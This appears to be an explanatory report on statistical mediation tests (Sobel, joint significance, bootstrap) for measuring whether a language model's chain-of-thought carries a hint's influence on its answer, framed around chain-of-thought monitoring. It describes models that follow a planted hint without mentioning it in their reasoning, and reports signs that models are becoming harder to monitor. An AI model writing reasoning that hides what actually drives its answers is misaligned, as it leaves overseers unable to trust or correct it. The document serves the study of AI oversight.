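# Testing whether chain-of-thought mediates a model's answer: the Sobel test, the intersection-union test and their alternatives

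## Direct and indirect effects in a model that writes out its reasoning

Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods that divide the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. The methods were developed in psychology and epidemiology and later spread to genomics. In the 2020s researchers began to apply them to chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), an early example, treats the question as the cause, the chain of reasoning as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. Researchers want to know whether a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer, or reaches the answer some other way and writes the reasoning alongside.

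### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before answering. It writes reasoning text conditioned on the prompt, then writes an answer conditioned on both the prompt and the reasoning text. The prompt can therefore affect the answer directly as well as through the reasoning text.

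The reasoning text is also a random draw, so running the same prompt twice will usually yield different reasoning and sometimes a different answer. The overall probability of an answer is therefore its probability given the prompt and one particular reasoning text, averaged over all the texts the model might have written for that prompt. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) write out this average in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. Because the reasoning varies between runs, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single reasoning text is not enough to judge a model by.

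There is good reason to expect the text to matter on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases this argument on the Transformer, the architecture that nearly all leading models use. Computation for each token runs upward through a fixed stack of layers, and results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through tokens the model has written. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Easy questions don't need such a chain, but a model may still write out reasoning for them because of what the paper calls a propensity to think out loud. That reasoning may not affect the answer.

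Overseers care about the difference because they read this text to catch misbehaviour. The reader is often another AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says that one AI agent typically reviews another's actions along with the reasoning text used to plan them. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring actions and final outputs alone did far worse than monitoring the reasoning. But Anwar and colleagues point out that reasoning is useful to a monitor only while it remains coupled to what the model does. Korbak and colleagues ask for measures of its causal relevance, such as perturbing the reasoning and checking whether the output changes. Such measures have become more urgent, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill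 and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) both report signs that models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The professor's hint

A multiple-choice question can be put to a model in two versions. The plain prompt contains only the question, and the hinted prompt adds a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." Macar and colleagues used that wording on questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style problems, and their hint always named a wrong option. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, attributed the hint to a Stanford professor and picked the suggested option at random from those the model had not chosen without the hint, so that a switch to it would stand out.

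Macar and colleagues ran a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 100 times on each question with the hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked a run in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor in its reasoning.

There are two possible explanations for such a run. The hint may have influenced the reasoning, which then led to B, or it may have left the reasoning unchanged and affected the choice of letter directly, since the professor's sentence was still in the prompt when the model answered. A hint can alter reasoning without being mentioned in it, so its absence from the text doesn't show which explanation is right. Macar and colleagues found, for example, that the token "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written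 when the prompt contained a hint.

In mediation terms, the change of prompt is the cause, the reasoning text is the mediator, and the probability of answering B is the outcome. The first link, a, is the hint's effect on the text. The second link, b, is the text's effect on the answer while the prompt stays the same. The total effect of the hint is the whole change it makes in the probability of B. The indirect effect is the part of that change that goes through the text, and the direct effect is the part that goes straight from prompt to answer.

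### Effects as regression coefficients

The older way of making this precise needs the mediator to be a number. Suppose, then, that a score M between 0 and 1 captures the reasoning text, say the share of its sentences that favour B. Let X be 1 with the hint and 0 without it, and let Y be the probability of B. Miles and Chambaz (2021), in *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis*, set out the standard pair of linear regressions, which without their background variables are:

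M = m₀ + aX + error

Y = y₀ + c′X + bM + error

Here a is the amount by which the hint moves the score, b is the amount by which one unit of score moves the answer at a fixed prompt, and c′ is the direct effect. Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (y₀ + b·m₀) + (c′ + ab)X + error

so the total effect is c′ + ab, and the indirect effect is the product ab.

In a made-up example, the model answers B on 20% of runs without the hint and 60% with it, a total effect of 40 points. The hint raises the average score from 0.2 to 0.7, so a = 0.5. With the prompt held fixed, reasoning that favours B in every sentence makes B 50 points more likely than reasoning that never favours it, so b = 0.5. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 points, which leaves 15 points for the direct effect. Miles and Chambaz use the same algebra to examine whether better cognition explains the effect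 of a cognitive therapy on self-esteem in patients with schizophrenia.

The product equals the indirect effect only if both regressions have the right form and no unmeasured factor affects both the score and the answer. In the hint experiment, these conditions are easier to meet for a than for b. The experimenter decides which runs get the hint, so a comes from a true experiment. The model writes its own reasoning, so b is estimated by comparing runs whose reasoning happened to differ.

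Miles and Chambaz also treat a common departure from the simple form, in which the mediator's effect on the outcome depends on the level of the cause. For instance, reasoning that favours B might affect the answer more when the prompt also includes the professor's opinion. Adding a term dXM to the second regression changes the second link from b to b + dX. The indirect effect then has two values, ab at the plain prompt and a(b + d) at the hinted one.

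### Pearl's counterfactual definitions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a definition that doesn't assume linear relationships or require reducing the text to a score. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) points out that one can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediator fixed and changing the cause, but that no such method isolates an indirect effect, because the direct arrow from cause to outcome keeps operating whichever variables are held fixed. Pearl therefore let the cause take one value along the direct arrow and a different value along the arrow to the mediator.

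Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug's indirect effect on a patient is the change from their untreated condition if they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. The direct effect is the change if they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediator, here aspirin, takes the value it would have taken by itself in one condition or the other. A "controlled" direct effect fixes the mediator at a value the experimenter chooses, and can differ from the natural one. For example, if a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is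 not. Similarly, the direct effect of a hint on a language model's answer may depend on whether the experimenter fixes the reasoning at text the model would have written anyway or at a passage written by hand.

For the hint, write Y(1, M(0)) for the probability of B under the hinted prompt when the reasoning is what the model would have written under the plain one, and likewise for the other combinations. M now stands for the text itself. Pearl's definitions become:

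Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Again with made-up figures, the four combinations might give these probabilities of B:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 20% | 45% |
| Hinted prompt | 30% | 60% |

The 20% and 60% cells describe the model's ordinary behaviour, and the other two are mixtures that never occur in normal use. The indirect effect is 45 − 20 = 25 points and the direct effect is 30 − 20 = 10 points. They add up to 35 points, but the total effect is 60 − 20 = 40. The remaining five points arise only when the hint and the reasoning written under it are present together.

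Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from hinted prompt to plain. With the hinted reasoning in place, removing the hint lowers the probability from 60% to 45%, a change of −15 points, and 25 − (−15) = 40. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In the table they do not, so an auditor who reports what share of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning needs to say which prompt was held fixed. The share is 25 of 40 points, or 63%, with the plain prompt held fixed, and 60 − 30 = 30 of 40 points, or 75%, with the hinted prompt held fixed.

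The mixed cells cannot be observed in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. *Improving Efficiency of Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses* (2021) notes that data often cannot determine the natural indirect effect without further assumptions. With a language model, an experimenter controls the input and can therefore place the hinted reasoning after the plain prompt and record the answer. This report calls this a text swap. Macar and colleagues use the name "transplant resampling" for their version, in which the model continues from a transplanted portion of the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava define their direct and indirect effects by swapping whole reasoning texts, and measure them on the probability of the hinted option. Paul and colleagues use the same combinations but score whether the answer is correct. In their example, the original question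 is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the substitute reasoning comes from a version of the question about Neptune. Their indirect effect is the accuracy the model loses when the reasoning is substituted.

All of these quantities are averages over questions and over random draws of text. A hint might lead the reasoning towards B on some questions and lead it to argue against the professor on others. The average indirect effect could then be near zero even though the text affected the answer every time. Pearl also defines the effects for a single case, and by that definition each of these questions would have an indirect effect.

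### The vocabulary of testing

An auditor has to estimate the true probabilities from counts over a limited number of runs, and so has to allow for chance. The null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test is designed to refute, usually that some effect is exactly zero. The test rejects the null when results like those observed would be sufficiently unlikely if the null were true. A type I error is the rejection of a true null. By convention, researchers design tests to make this error at most 5% of the time when the null is true, a limit called the level of the test. Power is the probability that a test rejects a false null, and it rises with the size of the effect and the number of runs. A conservative test makes type I errors less often than its level allows, which usually reduces its power.

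A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. If B comes up in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it, the estimated total effect is 40 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is about 6 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 28 to 52. Zero is well outside that interval, so a test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis of no total effect.

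When testing the indirect effect, a type I error means concluding that a model's reasoning carries the hint's influence when it does not, which falsely reassures anyone relying on that reasoning. Low power raises the risk of dismissing reasoning that does carry the influence.

### Three ways to have no indirect effect

"The hint has no total effect" describes one state of affairs, a single number equal to zero. "The hint has no indirect effect" means, in the regression form, that ab = 0, and a product is zero as soon as either factor is. *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* (2022) writes the null in just this way, and in *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) it breaks down into cases that exclude one another:

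- a = 0 and b ≠ 0. The hint leaves the reasoning as it was. The answer does depend on the reasoning, and if the professor's opinion has any influence, it acts on the answer directly.
- a ≠ 0 and b = 0. The hint changes what the model writes, but the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote.
- a = 0 and b = 0. The hint does not touch the reasoning, and the reasoning does not touch the answer. This is the double null.

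Statisticians call a hypothesis that covers several such possibilities a composite null. A test of the indirect effect does not distinguish between them, but the difference matters to an overseer. When only a is zero, the reasoning still affects the answer and is worth reading, though it will not reveal the influence of the professor's opinion. When b is zero, the reasoning does little to explain the answer and may even mislead, since the model could discuss the professor's opinion at length without affecting the letter it chooses.

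The composite null also makes trouble for the mathematics. Plot a along the horizontal axis of a graph and b along the vertical. The points with no indirect effect are the two axes themselves, a cross of infinitely many points, with the double null at the centre. To hold its error rate to 5%, a test must do so at every point of the cross, and the estimate of ab behaves differently from one part to another. Let e and f be the chance errors in the estimates of a and b. The product of the estimates is

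(a + e)(b + f) = ab + af + be + ef

Suppose a = 0, b = 0.5 and the errors in their estimates, e and f, are typically about 0.1 in size. The error in the product is then be + ef. The first term is typically about 0.05 and the second about 0.01, so the first dominates, and it follows a bell curve because e does. At the centre of the cross, where b is also 0, only ef remains. It is much smaller, and it bunches far more tightly around zero than a bell curve does. Miles and Chambaz show that more data does not remove the difficulty, because for any sample size there is a region around the centre where the usual bell-curve approximation is poor and traditional tests have very little power.

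They also remark that one should often expect the truth to lie in that region. Geneticists run into this when they screen many sites on the genome as possible mediators, say between socioeconomic status and blood sugar. An auditor of language models could run into it with an easy question and a hint that the model disregards. The hint doesn't change the reasoning, and the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning. The auditor does not know in advance which part of the cross applies, and may not be able to tell from the data.

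### Four positions

Researchers and auditors can take four broad positions on how to test whether the written reasoning mediates the answer. The first is to estimate a and b, multiply them, and divide the product by its approximate standard error, as the Sobel test does. The second also uses regression, but tests each link separately and declares mediation only when both tests reject the null hypothesis. This is the intersection-union test. The third is that experimenters who can rerun a model at will have reason to skip both tests, because they can move reasoning text from one prompt to another and measure how much the answer changes. The fourth and most sceptical position is that none of these procedures measures faithfulness, the agreement between the stated reasoning and the process that produced the answer, because a text can help to cause an answer and still misdescribe how the model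 reached it.

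## The case for testing the product of the two links, as the Sobel test does

The indirect effect in the regression model is a single number, ab. Supporters of the first position conclude that an auditor should estimate it, put a margin of error on it and test whether it is zero.

### From causal steps to the product

For decades most psychologists used a different procedure, proposed by Reuben Baron and David Kenny in 1986. *Testing Mediation with Regression Analysis* (Newsom, 2025) sets out its four steps. For the professor's hint, a researcher would first check that the hint changes the answer, then that it changes the reasoning score, and then that the score predicts the answer. The fourth step regresses the answer on the hint and the score together, and the score must still have a significant effect (one that a test distinguishes from zero). The researcher calls the mediation "full"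 if the hint no longer has a significant effect in that regression, and "partial" if it does.

The first step can end the analysis too early. Suppose the professor's sentence directly adds 20 points to the probability of B, but also leads the model to argue against the professor, which takes 20 points away. The total effect is zero and the researcher stops, even though the reasoning had a large effect on the answer. Newsom adds that the total effect tends to have a larger standard error than the indirect effect, so a study can be large enough to detect the indirect effect but too small to detect the total effect. Preacher and Hayes (2008) object that completing all four steps gives the researcher neither an estimate of the indirect effect nor a standard error for it.

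In 1981, Charles Judd and Kenny suggested estimating the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. In linear regression, this equals a times b. Michael Sobel published a standard error for that product in 1982. Later advice moved towards testing the indirect effect itself. Newsom tells researchers with a mediation hypothesis to test it even when the cause has no significant overall effect on the outcome.

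### Deriving the Sobel statistic

Sobel used the delta method, a general technique for finding the standard error of a quantity calculated from other estimates. It treats the calculation as a straight line near the true values. Of the three error terms in the estimated product, be + af + ef, it drops the last, which is usually much the smallest. Write sa and sb for the standard errors of the estimates of a and b. The estimates are independent, as *Methods for Large-scale Single Mediator Hypothesis Testing* notes, so the variances of the remaining terms add up:

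variance of the product ≈ b²sa² + a²sb²

The Sobel statistic is the estimated product divided by the square root of this variance, with the estimates of a and b standing in for the unknown true values:

T = ab / √(b²sa² + a²sb²)

Now let Za = a/sa and Zb = b/sb. These are the usual test statistics for the separate links, and each measures how many standard errors an estimate lies from zero. Dividing the top and bottom of T by sa × sb gives

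T = ZaZb / √(Za² + Zb²)

T is always closer to zero than either Za or Zb. If Zb is very large, T is almost equal to Za, so the result depends almost entirely on the weaker link. If the two are equal, T is Za divided by √2.

When exactly one link is zero, T follows the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), in large samples. This is the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The auditor uses it to compute a p-value, the probability of a T at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis were true. A test at the 5% level rejects the null when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If both link estimates are the same number of standard errors from zero, that number must be more than about 2.77 for the test to reject.

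### A worked example

Suppose an auditor again scores each reasoning text from 0 to 1 for how far it argues for B, then fits the two regressions and gets a = 0.50 and b = 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.20. The product is 0.22, so the auditor estimates that the hint adds 22 percentage points to the probability of B by changing the reasoning.

The first link has Za = 0.50/0.20 = 2.5 and the second has Zb = 0.44/0.20 = 2.2. Then

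T = (2.5 × 2.2) / √(2.5² + 2.2²) = 5.5 / 3.33 ≈ 1.65

and the p-value is about 0.10. The auditor cannot reject the null at the 5% level, although each link is significant by itself. The standard error of the product is 0.133, which gives a 95% interval from −4 to 48 points.

The data are compatible with no indirect effect, but also with one of more than 40 points, so this result does not show that the model ignored its reasoning. The auditor needs more runs. If four times as many runs gave the same estimates, both standard errors would halve, T would double to 3.3, and the interval would narrow to between 9 and 35 points.

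Other versions of the test use slightly different standard errors. One, named after Leo Aroian, adds sa²sb² to the variance to account for the term the delta method drops. Another, named after Leo Goodman, subtracts the same amount. In this example, the p-value is 0.11 with Aroian's version and 0.08 with Goodman's. Preacher and Hayes say the choice of formula usually makes a negligible difference.

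### Where the bell curve fails

A more serious problem is that the Sobel test assumes the estimated product follows a bell curve. Suppose the true values of the two links are 0.50 and 0.44, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.20. If both estimates are one standard error too high, the product is 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.448, which is 0.228 above the truth. If both are one standard error too low, the product is 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072, which is only 0.148 below it. The distribution of the estimated product is therefore skewed, with a longer tail on the side away from zero. The interval from −4 to 48 points is symmetric around 22, so it reaches too far down and not far enough up. The skew fades as the standard errors shrink, and Preacher and Hayes recommend the bell-curve version only for large samples or large effects.

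More data does not fix the delta method's approximation at the double null, where both links are zero. The method relies on how fast the product ab changes as a or b changes. This slope is b with respect to a, and a with respect to b. At the double null both slopes are zero, so the straight-line approximation gives a variance of zero and the whole error comes from the dropped term, ef. The auditor can still calculate T, because the estimates of a and b are never exactly zero, but T no longer follows the standard normal curve.

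Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampling-based Tests in Mediation Analysis*, give a short proof of what happens instead, a result they credit to a 1993 paper by Glonek. At the double null, Za and Zb are independent and each follows the standard normal curve. Plot them as the coordinates of a point, and let R be its distance from the origin and θ its angle. Every angle is equally likely. Since Za = R cos θ and Zb = R sin θ, the square root in the formula for T is simply R, and

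T = (R cos θ × R sin θ) / R = ½ R sin 2θ

Doubling a uniformly random angle gives another uniformly random angle, so R sin 2θ has the same distribution as R sin θ. R sin θ is Zb, which is standard normal. T is therefore distributed as half a standard normal variable, with variance 1/4 and standard deviation 1/2.

The cut-off of 1.96 is then 3.92 standard deviations from zero, so a test with a nominal level of 5% rejects the null about 0.009% of the time, or once in roughly 11,000 audits instead of once in 20. A cut-off of 0.98 would bring the error rate back to 5% when both links are zero, but the auditor doesn't know whether they are. Kundu, Chen and Song (2026) warn in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways* that a cut-off based on N(0, 1/4) inflates the error rate when only one link is zero. In that case T would pass 0.98 about a third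 of the time.

An auditor who worries mainly about false reassurance might welcome a test that so rarely finds mediation where there is none. But the test can miss mediation when both links are real but weak. For instance, two links that are each 2.5 standard errors from zero give a T of only 1.77 and a p-value of 0.08. *Mediation Analysis*, a tutorial from McGill University, no longer recommends the Sobel test because of its low power.

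### The percentile bootstrap

Most supporters of testing the product have responded by keeping ab and giving up the bell curve. Their usual replacement is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly resampling the data. The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap. Following the description by Preacher and Hayes, an auditor with 200 runs would:

1. Draw 200 runs at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all. Each run keeps its own prompt, reasoning score and answer.
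2. Fit both regressions to the new sample and multiply the resulting estimates of a and b.
3. Repeat the first two steps at least 1,000 times, recording the product each time.
4. Sort the products from lowest to highest. With 1,000 of them, the 25th and the 976th are the ends of the 95% interval.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if zero lies outside the interval.

The spread of these products approximates the spread the auditor would see by repeating the audit many times. The interval comes from the sorted products, so it can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other.

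Preacher and Hayes tried this on data from 141 employees. They asked whether helpful colleagues make new staff more satisfied with their jobs by helping them form good working relationships, one of three mediators in their model. The estimated indirect effect was 0.080 with a standard error of 0.027, so a symmetric 95% interval would run from 0.027 to 0.133. The percentile interval ran from 0.031 to 0.139, slightly higher at both ends, as expected from the skew. Both methods found the effect significant.

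In the worked example, the skew changes the conclusion. The Monte Carlo method is similar to resampling, but it needs only the estimates and their standard errors, not the raw data. A computer draws values of a from a bell curve centred on 0.50 and values of b from another centred on 0.44, both with a standard deviation of 0.20, and multiplies each pair. About 2% of the products fall below zero. A 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5%, so it runs from about 1 point to about 54, while the Sobel interval ran from −4 to 48. An auditor using the Monte Carlo interval would narrowly reject the null hypothesis on the same estimates that gave the Sobel test a p-value of 0.10.

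Newsom recommends either the percentile bootstrap or the Monte Carlo method. He advises against using the bootstrap only to get a standard error and then dividing ab by it, because this brings back the assumption of symmetry. In 2008, Preacher and Hayes recommended a bias-corrected bootstrap, which shifts the percentiles to correct for bias in the estimate. Newsom now prefers the uncorrected version because the correction can raise the type I error rate.

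The bootstrap deals with the skew but not with the double null. Kundu and colleagues found in simulations that a bootstrapped Sobel test was still conservative there. Kundu's group and Roy and colleagues both keep the Sobel statistic but calculate it on many separate pieces of the data, then judge the average against the variation between pieces. At the double null, the variation and the typical size of the average are both half as large, so the change cancels out.

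### An effect size with an interval

The best argument for working with ab is that it estimates the size of the effect as well as testing whether there is one. A very large audit might estimate the indirect effect at 1 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5. That effect would be statistically significant, but the reasoning would hardly matter to the answer. The small audit in the worked example estimated the effect at 22 points, but the result was not significant on the Sobel test. Someone who saw only the two test results would conclude that the reasoning mattered in the first audit and not in the second. The estimates and intervals show that the first effect is tiny and that the second may be large, though more data is needed to tell.

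*Effect Size Measures for Mediation Models* (Preacher and Kelley, 2011) argues that an effect size measure should be on a meaningful scale, come with a confidence interval and not depend on sample size. It adds that a and b on their own do not convey the full meaning of an indirect effect. The size of a, for example, depends on how the auditor scores the reasoning. If the score ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the worked example would have a = 50 and b = 0.0044. The product would still be 0.22, because the units of the score cancel. The indirect effect is in the units of the outcome, here the probability of B, which an overseer can understand without knowing how the score works.

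An indirect effect can be statistically significant but small, as in Preacher and Kelley's example, which uses data from 432 high-school students surveyed over three years. Students who valued achievement more were less tolerant of deviant behaviour a year later, and reported less of it themselves the year after that. One extra point on the achievement scale had an indirect effect of −0.028 on the deviance score, with an interval from −0.039 to −0.019. By the formula above, T is about −5.5, which is very strong evidence that the effect is not zero. But the effect is only about a tenth of a standard deviation of the deviance score.

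Some common methods don't estimate the indirect effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a 2021 review of 174 studies, counted 28 that used such methods. Fourteen of these used the causal steps method and five tested the two links jointly.

Auditors may also want to report what share of the hint's effect goes through the reasoning. If the total effect in the worked example were 40 points, the share would be 22/40, or 55%. Newsom cautions that this ratio is unstable in smaller samples, such as those with fewer than 400 cases. It can also be misleading if the auditor records each answer as B or not B and uses logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Preacher and Hayes point out that the direct effect and ab then no longer add up to the total effect.

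The case for reporting ab is stronger than the case for the Sobel test, because an auditor who tests each link separately can still multiply the estimates and publish a bootstrap interval for the product. The product alone doesn't show which link is weak. An indirect effect of 5 points could come from a = 0.5 and b = 0.1 or from a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, and an overseer can tell which only if the auditor also reports a and b.

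## The case for testing each link separately, as the intersection-union test does

The indirect effect is a product, so it is nonzero only when both of its factors are. On the second position, an auditor who wants to show that the hint acts through the reasoning should therefore show that the hint changes the reasoning and that the reasoning changes the answer. The auditor runs an ordinary test on each link and claims an indirect effect only if both tests reject the null hypothesis. This keeps Baron and Kenny's tests of the two links but drops their requirement of a total effect. It also avoids having to work out the sampling distribution of the product of the two estimates.

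### The intersection-union principle

The general method comes from quality control. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) considers a buyer of upholstery fabric. The American trade standard of the time required a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds, a tear strength of at least 6 pounds, and minimum grades for colourfastness, among other things. Fabric that fails any of these requirements is unacceptable. Berger tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The null hypothesis is that at least one property falls short, so a type I error means buying unacceptable fabric.

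Purdue University's course notes *Hypothesis Testing* explain the test's name. The null hypothesis is a union of simpler ones (this property fails, or that one does), and the combined test rejects it only for outcomes in the intersection, where every separate test rejects. *IUSMMT*, a method for finding genes that mediate between chemical marks on DNA and cancer survival, uses the same form of null for mediation. For the hint, the null is "a = 0 or b = 0".

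To prove that the combined test's error rate is at most 5%, we assume the null is true, which means at least one link is zero.

- If a = 0, the test of a rejects at most 5% of the time. The combined test rejects only on those occasions when the test of b rejects too, so it also rejects at most 5% of the time.
- If b = 0, the same argument applies with the links exchanged.
- If both are zero, either argument will do.

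Researchers who run two tests usually have to make each one stricter. Under the Bonferroni correction, for example, they would test each link at 2.5%. This is necessary when a rejection by either test counts as a finding, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The intersection-union test requires both tests to reject, so adding the second test can only reduce the number of rejections, and neither test needs to be stricter.

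The argument holds even if the two tests are dependent or of different kinds. Berger's buyer could use one procedure for average strength and another for the share of samples that pass a flame test. An auditor could test the first link by comparing runs with and without the hint, and the second with a separate experiment. The same principle can help to show that a direct effect is negligible, by rejecting both the hypothesis that it is too far above zero and the hypothesis that it is too far below.

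But the guarantee holds only if each separate test keeps its false positive rate at the intended level. Suppose an unmeasured factor affects both the reasoning score and the answer, causing the test of b to reject a true null 15% of the time. The combined test may then reject a true null nearly as often.

Berger also shows that the combined test is not always conservative, because its error rate rises to 5% when one property only just fails and all the others pass easily. In an audit, this happens when the model's answers depend heavily on its reasoning but the hint does not affect that reasoning. The test of b then rejects almost every time, so the combined result depends almost entirely on the test of a.

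### The larger of the two p-values

In mediation analysis this procedure is called the joint significance test or the MaxP test. Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect*, defines its p-value as the larger of the p-values for the two links. If that value is below 5%, both links are significant at the 5% level.

In the worked example, the first link was 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second was 2.2. Their p-values are 0.012 and 0.028, so the joint significance p-value is 0.028 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The Sobel test gave a p-value of 0.10 on the same estimates.

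The two p-values also show which link has weaker evidence. If they were 0.001 for a and 0.30 for b, the auditor could report good evidence that the hint changes what the model writes, but little evidence that this change affects the answer. A p-value of 0.30 doesn't show that b is zero, so the auditor should also publish the estimate of b and its confidence interval.

### Why the Sobel test rejects less often

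The different verdicts in the worked example are no accident. Squaring the Sobel statistic and taking its reciprocal gives

1/T² = 1/Za² + 1/Zb²

Both terms on the right are positive, so 1/T² is larger than either, and T is closer to zero than both Za and Zb. If |T| exceeds 1.96, |Za| and |Zb| must too. So whenever the Sobel test rejects, the joint significance test does too. Miles and Chambaz credit this result to Huang (2019) and to van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2024).

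The joint significance test can reject when the Sobel test does not. It rejects if Za and Zb are both above 1.96. The Sobel test rejects only if Zb is above 3.16 when Za is 2.5, or above 9.85 when Za is 2.0.

The joint significance test rejects more often than the Sobel test while keeping its error rate within 5%, and the extra rejections can add a good deal of power. Suppose the true links were 2.5 and 2.2 standard errors from zero. The joint significance test would detect the indirect effect in about 42% of audits (71% for the first link times 59% for the second), and the Sobel test in about 20%. With four times as many runs, both tests would reject nearly every time.

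The Monte Carlo interval from the worked example did exclude zero, but it too rejects less often than the joint significance test. Suppose both estimates are positive. A simulated product is negative when exactly one of the two simulated links is negative. If a share q of the simulated values of a fall below zero, and a share r of those of b, the share of negative products is

q(1 − r) + r(1 − q) = q + r(1 − 2q)

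The share of products that are negative is at least q, because q is below one half, and by the same reasoning at least r. The 95% interval excludes zero only if fewer than 2.5% of the products are negative, so q and r must both be below 2.5%, which puts both links more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the two links are equally strong, each has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero for the joint significance test to reject, 2.24 for the Monte Carlo interval to exclude zero, and 2.77 for the Sobel test to reject.

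Statisticians who screen many mediators at once have largely accepted the argument. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, build their procedure on the MaxP test because earlier work found it better than the Sobel test in theory and in practice. Li, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Identifying Damage Pathways Linking Sequence Composition to Storage Failure*, use both approaches on data stored in synthetic DNA. They rank 320 types of molecular damage by the size of the estimated product, narrow the list, and apply the joint significance test to the remaining types, of which 14 pass.

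### Weak links

At the double null, each of the separate tests rejects in 5% of audits. The two estimates are independent, so both tests reject in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of audits. The Sobel test rejects in about 0.009%. In simulated clinical trials with up to 191 patients per arm, *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* found rates of 0.18% for the joint significance test and 0.02% for the Sobel test.

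Zhang derives the whole distribution of the joint significance p-value. When a null hypothesis is true, a p-value should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At the double null, the joint significance p-value is the larger of two such values, so it is below z only if both are, which has probability z². Half of these p-values are therefore above 0.71, when only 29% should be.

The test is also conservative when effects are real but weak. If each true link is one standard error from zero, each separate test rejects 17% of the time, but the joint significance test rejects only 2.9% of the time. That is less than the 5% error rate it can reach when there is no indirect effect. Roy and Zhang (2026), in *Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis*, describe both MaxP and Sobel as often underpowered in genetic studies, where the vast majority of candidate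 mediators have no mediating effect.

To reject more often than the joint significance test near the double null while keeping the 5% limit, a test has to give up a property that most people would take for granted: if it rejects for one pair of estimates, it should also reject for any pair further from zero on both links. Suppose a test with this property rejects when Za is 1.5 and Zb is 4. It must then reject whenever Za is at least 1.5 from zero and Zb at least 4 from zero. If a is zero and b is very strong, Zb will almost always be that far from zero, and Za will be about 13% of the time, so the error rate is about 13%. The error rate would also exceed 5% if the test rejected at any other point where the joint significance test does not, so no valid test with this property can reject more often. Berger cites a more general theorem along these lines, which Erich Lehmann proved for one-sided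 tests in 1952.

Several newer tests correct the conservatism, including those proposed by Miles and Chambaz, by Zhang, and in *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis*. But Miles and Chambaz's closed-form test can reject when both estimates are almost exactly zero and fail to reject when both are larger, which an auditor would have trouble explaining to an overseer.

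### Simulations in psychology

Psychologists reached a similar view in 2002, when MacKinnon, Lockwood, Hoffman and colleagues used simulations to compare 14 mediation tests. Baron and Kenny's causal steps had low power. Four methods, two of them based on the distribution of the product, had the most accurate error rates and the greatest power in most conditions, but in one important case they rejected true nulls too often. The joint significance test had the best balance of error rate and power across all cases.

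In *New Recommendations for Testing Indirect Effects in Mediational Models*, Yzerbyt, Muller and colleagues (2018) compared what they call the component approach, which tests each link, with the index approach, which tests a single number such as ab. They found that the most commonly used index tests can have a higher type I error rate than the joint significance test. Batailler, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2019) name the bootstrap as one such test in a conference poster on this work. The algebra for the Monte Carlo interval doesn't apply to the bootstrap, because the bootstrap resamples the data instead of assuming that each estimate follows a bell curve.

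Yzerbyt and colleagues also complain that researchers who publish only an index often fail to look critically at the links behind it. This matters for audits of language models because the evidence for the two links is so unequal. An auditor who reports only that ab is 0.22 and significant may lead readers to think that the random assignment of the hint supports the whole figure, when it supports only a.

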